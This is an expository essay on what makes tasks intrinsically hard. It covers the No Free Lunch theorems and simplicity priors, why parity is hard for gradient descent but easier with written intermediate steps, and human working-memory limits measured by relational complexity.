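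Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that equal weighting is a tool for proving theorems and was never meant to describe the world. He argues that knowing the true weights are uneven doesn't help anyone choose a learner, because uneven weights can favour any learner, and as many weightings favour one learner over another as the reverse. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting all weightings equally only makes the same assumption again, this time about the weightings themselves, and that Wolpert is the one who needs to justify it.

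Experience with past problems does not by itself tell us which targets to expect. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the same counting applies to whole problems, with past problems as the examples and the next problem as the untried input. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings a number, and only creatures that return it unchanged survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the original population contained all functions in equal shares and the fourth day brings a new number, only one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives it. For selection to produce creatures that generalise, the original population must have contained some functions in larger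 shares than others.

So equal weights have no justification, but neither logic nor experience alone is enough to choose other weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore prefer a weaker theorem that needs no weights: for every learner, there is a target on which it does badly and some other learner does well. A similar argument shows that no single ordering of targets by difficulty holds for all conceivable learners. For any two targets that fit the data, one learner always predicts the first and another always predicts the second, so each target is easier for a different learner. But this adds little to the lookup-table argument, since both learners have an answer built in.

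### Uneven targets

According to a result that Igel and Toussaint (2003) summarize in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search algorithms perform equally on a set of equally weighted problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any problem's values among the points always gives a problem that is also in the set. If the weights are uneven, the algorithms perform equally if and only if any two problems that are reshufflings of each other have the same weight.

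Very few sets of problems are closed under permutation. If each problem assigns one of two values to each of ten points, only about one set in 10³⁰⁵ is. Igel and Toussaint also report that the kinds of problems people face in practice are unlikely to form such sets. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, swapping two neighbouring cities on a long tour usually changes its length only slightly. If we shuffled the lengths among all the tours, the result would almost certainly not match any map.

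When a set is not closed, some algorithms perform better on it than others, so we have a reason to give those algorithms more weight when we compare the difficulty of its problems. But that reason comes from the set, and the theorem doesn't identify the better algorithms.

Lattimore and Hutter propose a way of weighting the possible targets of learning that is meant to suit every subject. Each extra bit in a target's shortest description, whose length is its Kolmogorov complexity, roughly halves the target's weight. They prove that some learner then beats chance, a result they call "extremely weak". The proof covers only the case in which all but a fixed number of inputs already have labels, and the advantage may be tiny.

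Lattimore and Hutter also bound the error of a learner that always picks the simplest target consistent with its examples. Suppose the target's shortest description has *K* bits and the learner gets *m* examples, chosen at random and making up a small share of all inputs. Its error rate is then at most about 2*K*/*m*, ignoring constants that they put at a few hundred bits. The bound falls to 2% at about 100,000 examples for a target of 1,000 bits, and at about a million for a target of 10,000 bits. This comes close to an intrinsic ordering of targets by the length of their shortest descriptions.

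The examples have to be varied, though. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits and the target is the first digit. If a learner has labels for only the first eight strings in numerical order, all its labels are zero. The simplest rule that fits them is "always zero", which is wrong for the other eight strings.

Wolpert responds that Lattimore and Hutter have assumed a different weighting, which is consistent with his theorem. That seems right, and the choice of language makes the problem worse. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any weighting is a preference for simplicity in some language, because we can always design a code that gives the most heavily weighted targets the shortest names. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise treats the choice of language as part of the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over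 others that fit the data equally well.

Hutter is an author of both the 2011 and the 2026 papers, but they treat simplicity differently. The earlier paper calls the bias towards simplicity universal. The later one drops absolute simplicity and measures the length of descriptions from the learner's "information vantage point", which includes everything the learner can look up. For example, a reader who has memorised *Hamlet* needs only the title to specify the text, while someone who starts with nothing needs a long description. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can outperform their ideal learner only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data, up to a constant. This is a good way to treat lookup tables, because it counts their stored answers as information held in advance. It also makes difficulty depend on what the learner already has.

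### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to ask which learner is best given the data alone. Many standard methods need a second input, a model, which is the set of rules they may choose from. The simplest method picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the examples. With *N* rules in the model and *n* independent random examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

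$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}.$$

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points for any target. A method that picks the rule with the most errors comes equally close to the worst rule in the model. The sensible method is therefore justified relative to any model that isn't too large, but the perverse one isn't. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) extends this conclusion to methods that also put weights on the rules.

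None of this contradicts Wolpert. If labels are random and there are many inputs, even the best rule in a modest model is hardly better than a coin flip, so coming close to it has no benefit. The guarantee also doesn't justify the model. That requires earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads back to the old problem of justifying induction.

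The matching claim about difficulty would be that a target has a definite difficulty only relative to a model. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the target is a rule on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and it sends 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The rules *x* and *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 fit these values equally well, though most people would guess *x*. A learner whose model contains the 361 rules of the form *ax* + *b* will choose *x*, while one whose model contains the 361 rules of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b* will choose the cubic.

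If the target is *x*, the first learner is right everywhere and the second is wrong about all 16 remaining numbers, and if the target is the cubic, the results are reversed. The models are the same size, so size is no reason to prefer either. Which target is harder to learn depends on the model, and can be calculated once the model is specified.

### Conceivable solvers and real ones

The averages in these theorems include every conceivable solver, and hardly any of these could exist. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 10¹⁵ kinds of input, and writing down a typical set of predictions for them takes about 140 terabytes. Solvers that fit into much less space can produce only a tiny share of the possible predictions, so people and actual machines are an extremely unrepresentative sample of conceivable solvers. The theorems prove that ranking targets by difficulty requires some weighting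 of solvers. Only experiments can settle whether real solvers disagree about which real tasks are hard.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, looked at both real tasks and real solvers. They first used trained neural networks to compress the labels in existing datasets. As in C-test ONE, the higher the probability the network assigns to a label, the fewer bits the label takes. For most of the datasets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, even after adding the size of the network and the code. Random labels are almost never compressible, so the labels in these datasets are very different from a typical draw from all possible labelings.

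They then took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per entry. Networks designed for photographs learned these too, and their solutions were compressible enough to guarantee most of their accuracy on new cases. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave far higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas than to complicated ones. The difference was greater in its larger versions, and it appeared even in untrained language models with random settings.

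This is good evidence that many neural networks have a similar bias, and that it suits much of the data people care about. It is weaker evidence about tasks in general, since people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, and it doesn't cover other kinds of solver. A shared bias toward short descriptions also can't fully explain difficulty. Parity, the question of whether a set of bits contains an even number of ones, can be described in one line, but a network trained by gradient descent can still fail to learn it.

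## Tasks that are easy to compute but hard to learn by gradient descent

Whether parity is easy depends on whether we mean that a program can compute it quickly, that a neural network of modest size can express it, or that training can find the right settings for that network from examples. In the version researchers use most, each input is a string of random bits, and the label indicates whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. The learner sees labeled inputs and has to predict the labels of new ones.

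Once the subset is known, computing the label is trivial. A program starts with "even" and switches its answer each time it meets a one in the subset. Expressing the rule is also easy. A typical network unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds an offset, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If *c* is the number of ones in a subset of three bits, and $[z]_+$ stands for *z* when *z* is positive and for 0 otherwise, then

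$$[c]_+ - 2[c-1]_+ + 2[c-2]_+$$

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for *c* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Three units are therefore enough. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that a single layer of *k* + 1 such units, with moderate weights, can express the parity of any *k* bits.

### Finding three bits among fifty

Suppose the hidden subset is 3 bits out of 50. There are 19,600 such subsets, so identifying one takes about 14 bits of information, and each label provides at most one. Each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so after 25 examples, probably only the right one is left. A computer can check all the candidates in a fraction of a second.

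If the subset could have any size, there would be about 10¹⁵ candidates, too many to check one by one. Gaussian elimination, which also solves XOR-SAT, finds the subset without checking each candidate. It treats each example as an equation. For instance, if an input has ones in positions 2, 7 and 9 and the label "odd", then an odd number of those positions belong to the subset. Slightly more than 50 examples usually give enough equations to determine which of the 50 positions belong to it. Solving them takes about 50³, or 125,000, simple steps, however large the subset is.

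### Why gradients carry so little signal

Gradient descent relies on partly correct solutions scoring better than wrong ones, which doesn't happen with parity. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 3, 17 and 42, and the learner guesses bits 3, 17 and 40. The guess is wrong whenever bits 40 and 42 differ, which is half the time on uniformly random inputs. A guess with no correct positions is also wrong half the time. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so accuracy stays at 50% until the learner has the whole subset right.

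A gradient is an average over examples, and for the simplest error measures each of its components is a correlation between the labels and some quantity the network computes. If the labels and this quantity both lie between −1 and 1, the squares of the quantity's correlations with all the different parities add up to at most 1. With 19,600 candidate parities, the typical correlation is therefore at most 1/140, and it takes around 20,000 examples to distinguish a correlation that small from chance. If the subset can have any size, the typical correlation is at most 3 × 10⁻⁸.

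Michael Kearns made this argument precise in 1998 with statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some quantity over all examples, accurate to within a tolerance τ, and the learner never sees individual examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the resulting lower bound: finding *k* hidden bits among *n* with *T* queries requires *T*/τ² to be at least proportional to $n^k$. Gradient descent on large batches of examples is essentially a learner of this kind, but Gaussian elimination isn't, because it adds individual examples together.

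Gaussian elimination and statistical-query learners can rank the same parity tasks in opposite orders. Elimination takes about a million steps to find 2 hidden bits among 100, but only 27,000 to find 10 among 30. The 100-bit task is far easier for a statistical-query learner, because it has 4,950 candidate sets of bits and the 30-bit task has 30 million.

Shoshani and Shamir point out two gaps in these bounds. The bounds allow the errors in the answers to be adversarial, whereas the errors in real training are random or absent. They also prove only that every learner fails on some parity, which may differ from learner to learner, so they don't explain why ordinary networks have trouble with a particular parity known in advance, such as the parity of all the bits.

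### Progress that the error rate doesn't show

When the subset is small, ordinary networks find it. Barak and colleagues trained several designs on the task with 3 hidden bits out of 50, and all of them learned it. The designs included small networks with 10 or 100 units, a single unit whose output follows a sine wave, and a transformer, the design behind language models. The group also systematically tested 15 configurations on tasks with 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were hidden, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples per step. In every combination of task size, configuration and batch size, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps, given a suitable learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly in line with the lower bound on these small problems, but faster on larger ones.

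In most runs, the error rate stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly to zero. There is good evidence against explaining this as random guessing that finally succeeded, though it looks that way. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights took similar times to learn even when they saw different examples. Widening the network to as many as three million units didn't speed up learning as that many parallel guesses would have.

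The weights on the hidden bits grow slowly, and the error falls only once they exceed all the others. In a unit that responds when most of the bits are ones, the gradient for a hidden bit depends on the unit's correlation with the parity of the other *k* − 1 hidden bits, while the gradient for an irrelevant bit depends on the unit's correlation with the parity of *k* + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the weights on the hidden bits grow slightly more at each step.

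The difference shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. For 3 bits out of 50, it is about 1/50, so detecting it takes about 2,500 examples, ignoring constants. The full proof for standard networks covers only subsets of even size and special initial weights, but Barak and colleagues measured similar differences in other settings. Anyone judging by the error rate halfway through training would conclude that the network had learned nothing.

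### One fixed parity

Shoshani and Shamir closed part of the gap they had identified by proving that standard training of a network with one hidden layer fails on any single parity whose size *k* is large enough. The initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution, and each training step includes a little random noise. On their measure, a useless network scores 0 and the exact parity scores −1. After *T* steps, the trained network's score is almost certainly within $e^{-k/18}$ of 0, unless *T* or some other quantity, such as the number of units, is exponentially large in *k*.

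The proof depends on how strongly a weighted vote correlates with the parity of *k* bits. If the weights are random, the correlation is typically exponentially small in *k*, which makes the gradient so weak that noise swamps it and the weights wander at random. If all the weights are equal, the correlation shrinks no faster than 1/√*k*. Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera had shown in 2022 that the same training method makes some progress on parity when the initial weights are whole numbers and the network uses an unusual kind of unit.

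The constants in the theorem are large. For a network with 100 units, weights and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 100,000 training steps on 2,000-bit strings, the theorem requires a parity over about 1,500 bits or more. If the parity covers all 2,000 bits, the theorem puts the score within 10⁻⁴⁸ of zero. For 50 bits, it covers no realistic training run. The theorem also uses a simplified error measure, and its proof doesn't extend to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parity is hard for a very broad class of networks, but leave open which class that is.

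They also note that a hardness result about one fixed target must depend on the algorithm and the model, because some learner has that target built in, as in the lookup-table argument.

Abbe and Colin Sandon had already found a less trivial exception in 2020. They contrived a network's wiring and initial weights so that stochastic gradient descent carries out the steps of an arbitrary program, including Gaussian elimination. The network learns any parity in polynomial time. The statistical-query bound doesn't apply, because a sufficiently precise gradient from a single example can record that example instead of an average. A stored answer helps with only one target, but this network stores a method that works for all parities. So parity is hard for gradient descent on networks that haven't been designed to learn it, but not on every network.

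### Flat ground instead of traps

Parity can be hard to learn by gradient descent even when local minima are not the problem. A local minimum is a setting of the network's weights where the error is not the lowest possible, but no small change reduces it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that avoids this problem. Their units are arranged in a tree and combine their inputs by multiplication. These networks can express every parity, and the statistical-query bound applies to gradient descent on them.

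Furman and colleagues proved that a local minimum is optimal if its weights are the smallest possible for the function it computes. From any setting that isn't optimal, some path leads lower without ever going up. The proof assistant Lean has verified the proof of their main result. The landscape does have saddle points, which are level at first but slope down in some direction further out. For the parity of *n* bits, the error near a half-learned solution falls no faster than the distance moved to the power of *n*/2. With 50 bits, moving 0.1 away lowers the error by about 10⁻²⁵ at most, ignoring constants, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow even though a path down exists.

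A month later, *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) used another measure of the gap between expressing a solution and finding it. Once the subset of *k* bits out of *n* is known, about *k* units are enough. To discover the subset, the network has to start with units that compute many different things, or see many examples. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of units that compute different things multiplied by the number of examples must reach about $n^{k-1}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 3 bits out of 50, that is 2,500. Once the network has found the solution, it may not need the extra units.

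### The same target with different examples

All this assumes that each bit is a fair coin flip. Suppose instead that each of the 50 bits is a one with probability 1/10. For each of the three hidden bits, the label is then "odd" 82% of the time when that bit is a one and 18% of the time when it is a zero. The other 47 bits don't affect the label. A learner can therefore find the subset by checking each bit separately, although the target function is the same.

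Even the order of the examples can affect how hard a task is to learn. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) studied training data that mixes sparse inputs, where most bits have the same value, with dense ones. They proved that, in some cases, a small network learns large parities if it sees the sparse inputs first. When the same mixture comes in random order, even wider or deeper fully connected networks need more training steps.

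### Written intermediate steps

Parity also becomes easier to learn when the model works through intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) splits the hidden subset into pairs. For a subset of eight bits, a simple transformer writes down the parities of four pairs, combines them into two results, and then combines those into the answer. If training supplies the correct value at every step, the model can learn any parity in a single gradient update. Without those values, it can still learn quickly if it has extra data for checking its own steps.

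Each step is a parity of only two bits, so the gradient is much stronger. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that standard networks need about $n^{k-1}$ training steps to learn the parity of $k$ hidden bits among $n$. With 50 bits, revealing one of three hidden bits would then reduce the training steps from about 2,500 to about 50.

About 50 inputs with only their final labels are enough to determine the subset. Intermediate answers give the learner more information per example, which one could argue makes it a different task, but Gaussian elimination could derive all of that information from the final labels. The intermediate answers put it in a form that gradient descent can use.

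In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a general measure of this kind of difficulty, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input symbols that a solver must look at together to learn anything useful about the answer, if it also knows how often each symbol occurs. For the parity of a hidden subset of *k* bits, the globality degree is *k*, as long as the subset contains no more than half of the input bits. They conjecture that ordinary transformers can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task exactly when its globality degree stays constant as inputs grow.

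The globality barrier is a supposed limit on what models can learn by gradient descent. It has been proved, under technical assumptions, for a variant of one task. In the original task, 2*n* points form either one ring or two, and the model has to decide whether two marked points are connected. No set of *n* − 1 links is enough to tell the two cases apart. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn this task within 100,000 training steps once *n* reached 7.

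If the model also writes the running parity after each bit, every step depends on only two earlier symbols, so the globality degree falls to 2. Giving the model room to write without training it on what to write doesn't appear to help. Even models trained on correct working can overfit to the number of steps in their training examples. In one test, models that had learned to follow a ring for 6 steps couldn't follow it for 12. Abbe and colleagues therefore designed an inductive scratchpad, in which the model produces each new step from only the question and the latest step. After training on strings of up to 30 bits, models with this scratchpad could compute parity on strings of up to 50 or 55 bits, depending on the run.

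A model may not need to train on parity to solve it. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), a one-layer transformer trained on "even pairs", which amounts to checking whether a string's first and last letters match, could solve parity step by step with no further training.

### When worked examples are rare

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. Some training examples gave only the answer, while others also included the running parity after each bit. When three quarters of the examples included the running parity, the models soon learned to write it out and get the right answer. When only a quarter included it, the models gave one-bit answers and did no better than chance, even after about ten million examples. Even a shallow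 transformer can express parity for strings of any length, so model size was not the obstacle. With 11 or 12 bits, the models eventually learned the task.

The change happens when about a third of the examples include worked solutions. A worked solution starts with the first input bit, and a bare answer matches that bit half the time. After writing that bit, a model that always picks the likelier next symbol continues the solution only if *p*, the share of examples with worked solutions, is greater than (1 − *p*)/2, the share with bare answers that match the bit. This requires *p* to be greater than 1/3.

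Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers. Accuracy quickly rose from chance to 100%, and answers grew from 1 step to 50. If a model samples answers in proportion to its training data, a quarter of them include the intermediate steps and are correct, while the other three quarters omit the steps and are correct half the time. Keeping only the correct answers raises the share with steps from 25% to 40%, and another round raises it to 57%.

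These results are also some evidence against the globality conjecture. The number of ones in a string determines the parity of all its bits, so this task has a very low globality degree, and transformers should learn it efficiently from answers alone if the conjecture is right. An experiment at one length can't refute a claim about growth with length, and Tsilivis and colleagues used transformers that read from left to right, unlike those in the conjecture. But *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) likewise derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all bits when models write out their steps, and a much worse one when they don't.

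A model that learns a task with written steps can do without them by the end of training. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), transformers first learn parity with written steps, which training then gradually replaces with blanks. The models learn to do the intermediate calculations internally and give the answer directly, which is hard to learn from answers alone.

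### When the labels contain errors

Label errors hurt elimination much more than gradient descent, because gradient descent averages over many examples. With elimination, a single wrong label among the 50 equations usually leads to a completely different subset. Barak and colleagues flipped 49% of the labels at random, and a network with 100 units could still find the 3 hidden bits among 50. This is strong evidence that such networks don't carry out elimination.

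At this size, a computer can still solve the noisy task by testing all 19,600 candidates on about 100,000 examples. Larger noisy parities are hard for every known method that learns from labels alone. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives the best known running time for *n* bits as roughly 2^(*n*/log *n*). Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that related problems are hard.

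Noisy parity is a better candidate for intrinsic difficulty than noiseless parity, because averaging and elimination both fail on it. But researchers believe it is hard largely because attempts to learn it have failed, and that belief applies only when the learner sees just the final labels. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* describes cases where access to the intermediate steps makes noisy parities learnable, even though errors accumulate across those steps.

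## Working-memory limits and human problem difficulty

Transformers learn parity far more easily when they write down intermediate steps. People also divide problems into steps, largely because working memory, the information a person can hold and use at one moment, is so limited. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the capacity of its central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults. If nearly all adults have about the same capacity, the amount a task requires them to hold in mind at once could measure its difficulty for people in general.

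### Counting variables

In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) propose a measure of this kind, relational complexity, which is the number of variables a person has to relate to each other in a single step. They argue that people become overloaded when this number is too high. "Fido is a dog" is a unary relation, with one variable. "Larger than" is binary, because it relates two things. Addition is ternary, since any two of the numbers in 3 + 2 = 5 determine the third. Proportion, as in 2/3 = 6/9, is quaternary.

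Storing things in memory is different from relating them to each other. Someone adding 79 and 86 mentally has to remember the 5 from the units column while adding the tens, but the 5 does not affect the rest of the calculation. They had to use the 9 and the 6 at the same time to get that 5.

Halford and colleagues estimate that adults can handle about one quaternary relation, a relation among four variables, at a time. The limit is soft, so performance gets worse around that point but doesn't fail completely. Part of their evidence came from memory research, in which George Miller's 1956 estimate of about seven items had been lowered to about four. They also cite a survey that asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. A three-way interaction involves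 four variables because it relates three causes to one outcome.

Halford and colleagues define a task's complexity as the number of variables in its hardest step, under "the least demanding strategy available to humans". A long task can therefore be simple if none of its steps is demanding, as when counting peas in a box. This definition is relative to a class of solvers. The number is the same for all adults with the same capacity and available strategies, but it could be different for an animal or a machine.

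This ranking also differs from a ranking by computational complexity. Some vision problems are NP-complete in their general form, yet people see without noticeable mental effort. Halford and colleagues attribute this to the visual system's specialised machinery, which their limit doesn't cover. Ordinary arithmetic needs very little computation but takes a lot of a person's attention.

### Segmentation and chunking

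One of two ways people manage tasks with more than four variables is segmentation, which means splitting a task into smaller steps and doing them one after another. The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is hard to segment. It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. The reader has to work out who saw, who was seen, who met, who was met, and who slept, and can't settle any of these five roles before reaching the verbs. "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" has the same five roles, but a reader can work them out one piece at a time.

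In 1994, Glenda Andrews and Halford tested sentences with one to five roles. Participants rated sentences with more roles as harder, especially when the clauses were nested. They called only sentences with four or five roles incomprehensible. Sentences with five roles received 88% of these judgments, and 96% of those five-role judgments were about nested sentences. This is good evidence that the number of roles matters most when people can't process the roles one at a time.

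Conceptual chunking means treating several related variables as one. Speed is distance divided by time, so someone who realises that covering the same distance in half the time doubles the speed is relating three variables. A speedometer shows speed as a single variable. That is enough for a driver who wants to stay under the limit, but to work out how speed depends on distance and time, the driver has to go back to all three variables. Chunks can also become parts of larger ones. Acceleration combines a change of speed with time, and force combines acceleration with mass, so a physicist can reason about force without relating more than four things at once.

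Chunking takes experience, which is why the same task can be hard for a beginner and easy for an expert. John Sweller, an educational psychologist, gives the example of chess in a comment published with Halford and colleagues' article. Strong players recognise tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces and know good moves for each, so they have far fewer things to relate than a beginner, who has to relate the pieces one by one.

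Sweller also gave a short puzzle that is surprisingly hard: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The day before yesterday is two days ago, and five days after that is three days from now. If that day is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

The puzzle is hard even though no step in this solution relates more than three quantities. Sweller points out that a version with numbers is much easier. If adding 5 to a number and then subtracting 2 gives 10, what is one more than the original number? The answer is 8. Halford, Wilson and Phillips respond in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes* that the load comes from planning the solution. People already know how to break up the sum, but with days they have to see how all the parts fit together before they can find any easy steps.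 Players of number scrabble likewise have to discover the easy version for themselves.

### Testing the limit

The most direct test is to give people a relation they can't split up. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and other colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of each factor depends on all the others. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Participants also became much less confident as the interactions grew more complex, according to a University of Queensland statement (2005). The university warned that overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of their task and make the wrong decision.

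The paper concludes that a structure with four variables is at the limit of human capacity, but the number depends on what counts as a variable. The 1998 article counts the outcome as well as the causes, so by its definition a four-way interaction has five variables. The results show that people have trouble at about this level of complexity, but they don't establish four as an exact limit.

The visual features of a graph also affect difficulty. *Learning to detect patterns in 2 × 2 graphs* trained 416 people to recognise either an interaction between two factors or the effect of one factor. Judging by the number of variables, the effect of one factor should be easier to recognise. However, many people learned the interaction from line graphs, while those looking for the effect of one of the two factors did poorly with both line and bar graphs. The interaction may have been easier to learn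 because lines with different slopes are easy to see.

Latin squares, which are similar to small sudoku puzzles, are another way to vary the number of variables. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 215 students four-by-four grids in which each of four shapes could appear only once per row and column. In binary problems, students could find the missing shape from a single row or column. Ternary problems required combining a row with a column, and quaternary ones required several rows and columns. Half the problems also needed an extra step.

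| Problem type | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 96% | 4.4 seconds |
| Ternary | 90% | 7.2 seconds |
| Quaternary | 60% | 9.8 seconds |

The extra step raised the average time from 5.9 to 8.4 seconds but had no clear effect on accuracy. This supports the idea that errors depend on the hardest step rather than the total amount of work.

One weakness is that each problem disappeared after 12 seconds, so some students may have run out of time on the quaternary ones. In another of Du and Sun's experiments, 220 students ordered letters using clues such as "G > K", with no time limit and without taking notes. Accuracy was 97% for ternary problems and 95% for quaternary ones, though the quaternary ones took about 63% longer. With enough time, people can apparently divide up some problems that would otherwise be too much for them.

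The number of steps matters more in tasks that require planning. Andrews, Halford and colleagues (2014), in *Planning Following Stroke*, used the Tower of London, in which people rearrange coloured discs on three pegs to match a picture in a given number of moves. The 83 participants had an average age of about 66, and 43 had had a stroke. Average scores were 96% of the maximum for binary problems, 79% for ternary and 38% for quaternary.

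But the number of moves predicted the scores better than relational complexity did, with correlations of −0.90 and −0.71. Relational complexity added nothing significant once the researchers accounted for moves and search depth, which is the number of preparatory moves someone has to consider before putting the first disc in its final place. There were only 15 problems, and the ones with more moves also tended to have higher relational complexity, so the experiment can't separate these influences very well. It does suggest that when people have to plan a sequence in their heads, difficulty depends on more than the hardest step.

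### Do adults share one limit?

Capacity appears to grow during childhood. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (Hansell, Halford and colleagues, 2015) summarizes earlier findings that most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. In one experiment, Andrews and Halford showed children pairs of coloured blocks, one above the other, which together implied an order for five blocks. The children worked out the order of the second and fourth blocks and then placed the third. When they ordered the second and fourth correctly, four-year-olds placed the third correctly 42% of the time, and six-year-olds 95%.

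Sweller doubts that such results measure capacity, because older children have had more practice at putting things in order and may have better chunks rather than more capacity. Halford and colleagues reply that knowledge and capacity interact, and that experimenters can use familiar materials and extensive training to make sure all the children know enough. That reduces the problem, but it's hard to rule out every difference in experience between a four-year-old and a six-year-old.

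The limit also varies among adults. Hansell and colleagues tested 787 twins and siblings, most of them in their late teens, on sentences, letter orders and Latin squares. The combined score correlated at 0.65 with IQ. A limit of four is therefore a typical value for a population, and a task with four variables may be manageable for one adult and too much for another.

### One puzzle, several stories

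The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Psychologists have created versions of the puzzle with different stories but the same positions, legal moves and shortest solutions. These versions, called isomorphs, are equally hard by any measure based only on the network of positions and moves.

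People find some versions of the Tower of Hanoi much harder than others. In *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) report a 1985 finding by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon that the hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with discs and pegs.

In two of the versions, three monsters of different sizes hold globes of different sizes. In the Move version, the monsters pass the globes to each other, and a monster that already holds a larger globe can't receive a smaller one. In the Change version, each monster keeps its globe but changes the globe's size, and can't make it the same size as a larger monster's globe. In this version, the monsters correspond to the discs and the globe sizes to the pegs. The Change version took about twice as long to solve.

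Checking whether a move is legal takes more working memory in some versions than in others. People can quickly compare two globes held by one monster, but they are slower when different monsters hold the globes, because they have to keep one in mind while looking at the other. In the Change version, they also have to imagine the new size before comparing it. When participants judged single moves, their response times rose with the number of things they had to imagine.

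These differences were far too small to explain the solution times by themselves, and the way people solved the puzzles explains the rest. They spent most of their time on slow moves that left them as far from the goal as when they started. Then, in the last minute or so, they moved quickly and almost without error to the solution, at about the same speed in every version. Kotovsky and Kushmerick argue that remembering and applying the rules at first left people no room to plan even two moves ahead, and that they could plan once practice had made the rules easy to use. A small extra load on each move could therefore greatly delay the solution.

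To test this explanation, they built a computer model with room for about five chunks in memory. The two main rules of the Move version initially take up three and four chunks, and those of the Change version take up four and five. Each time the model breaks a rule, it has some chance of learning that rule, which then takes up only one chunk. If the total load reaches five chunks, each item in memory has an even chance of being lost.

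Better tools can also reduce the load on working memory. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could move the pieces on a screen solved the Change version in half the time of those using pencil and paper. So the difficulty depended on people's tools, even within one population and with the same story.

### Concepts with long formulas

A concept can be hard to learn even when every example of it is easy to see. Jacob Feldman proposed in 2000 that the difficulty of learning a concept depends on the length of its shortest logical formula, measured by counting every mention of a feature. This is description length again, but in a language whose only operators are "and", "or" and "not".

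Suppose objects are large or small, red or blue, and square or round. The formula for the concept "large" has one term, and the formula for "large and red, or small and blue" has four. A much harder concept includes every object that has an odd number of the features large, red and square. This is the parity of three bits, and its shortest formula has ten terms.

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had people learn six types of concept, each picking out four of eight such objects. The one-term concept was easiest, followed by the four-term concept, then three others, and parity was hardest. Feldman tested many more concepts, with three or four features, and found that longer formulas generally made them harder to learn.

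Later work complicated this result. In 2006, Ronaldo Vigo showed that some of Feldman's formulas weren't the shortest possible. For example, "small and round, or blue and square" has four terms, as does "large and red, or small and blue", but it belongs to a type that people in the classic experiment found harder. It involves three features instead of two, so the number of features matches the order of difficulty here, but formula length doesn't. But parity also involves three features, and only formula length explains why it's harder than the others. In 2013, Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues found that the advantage of the two-feature concept over one of the middle types depended on conditions such as whether the instructions encouraged people to look for a rule.

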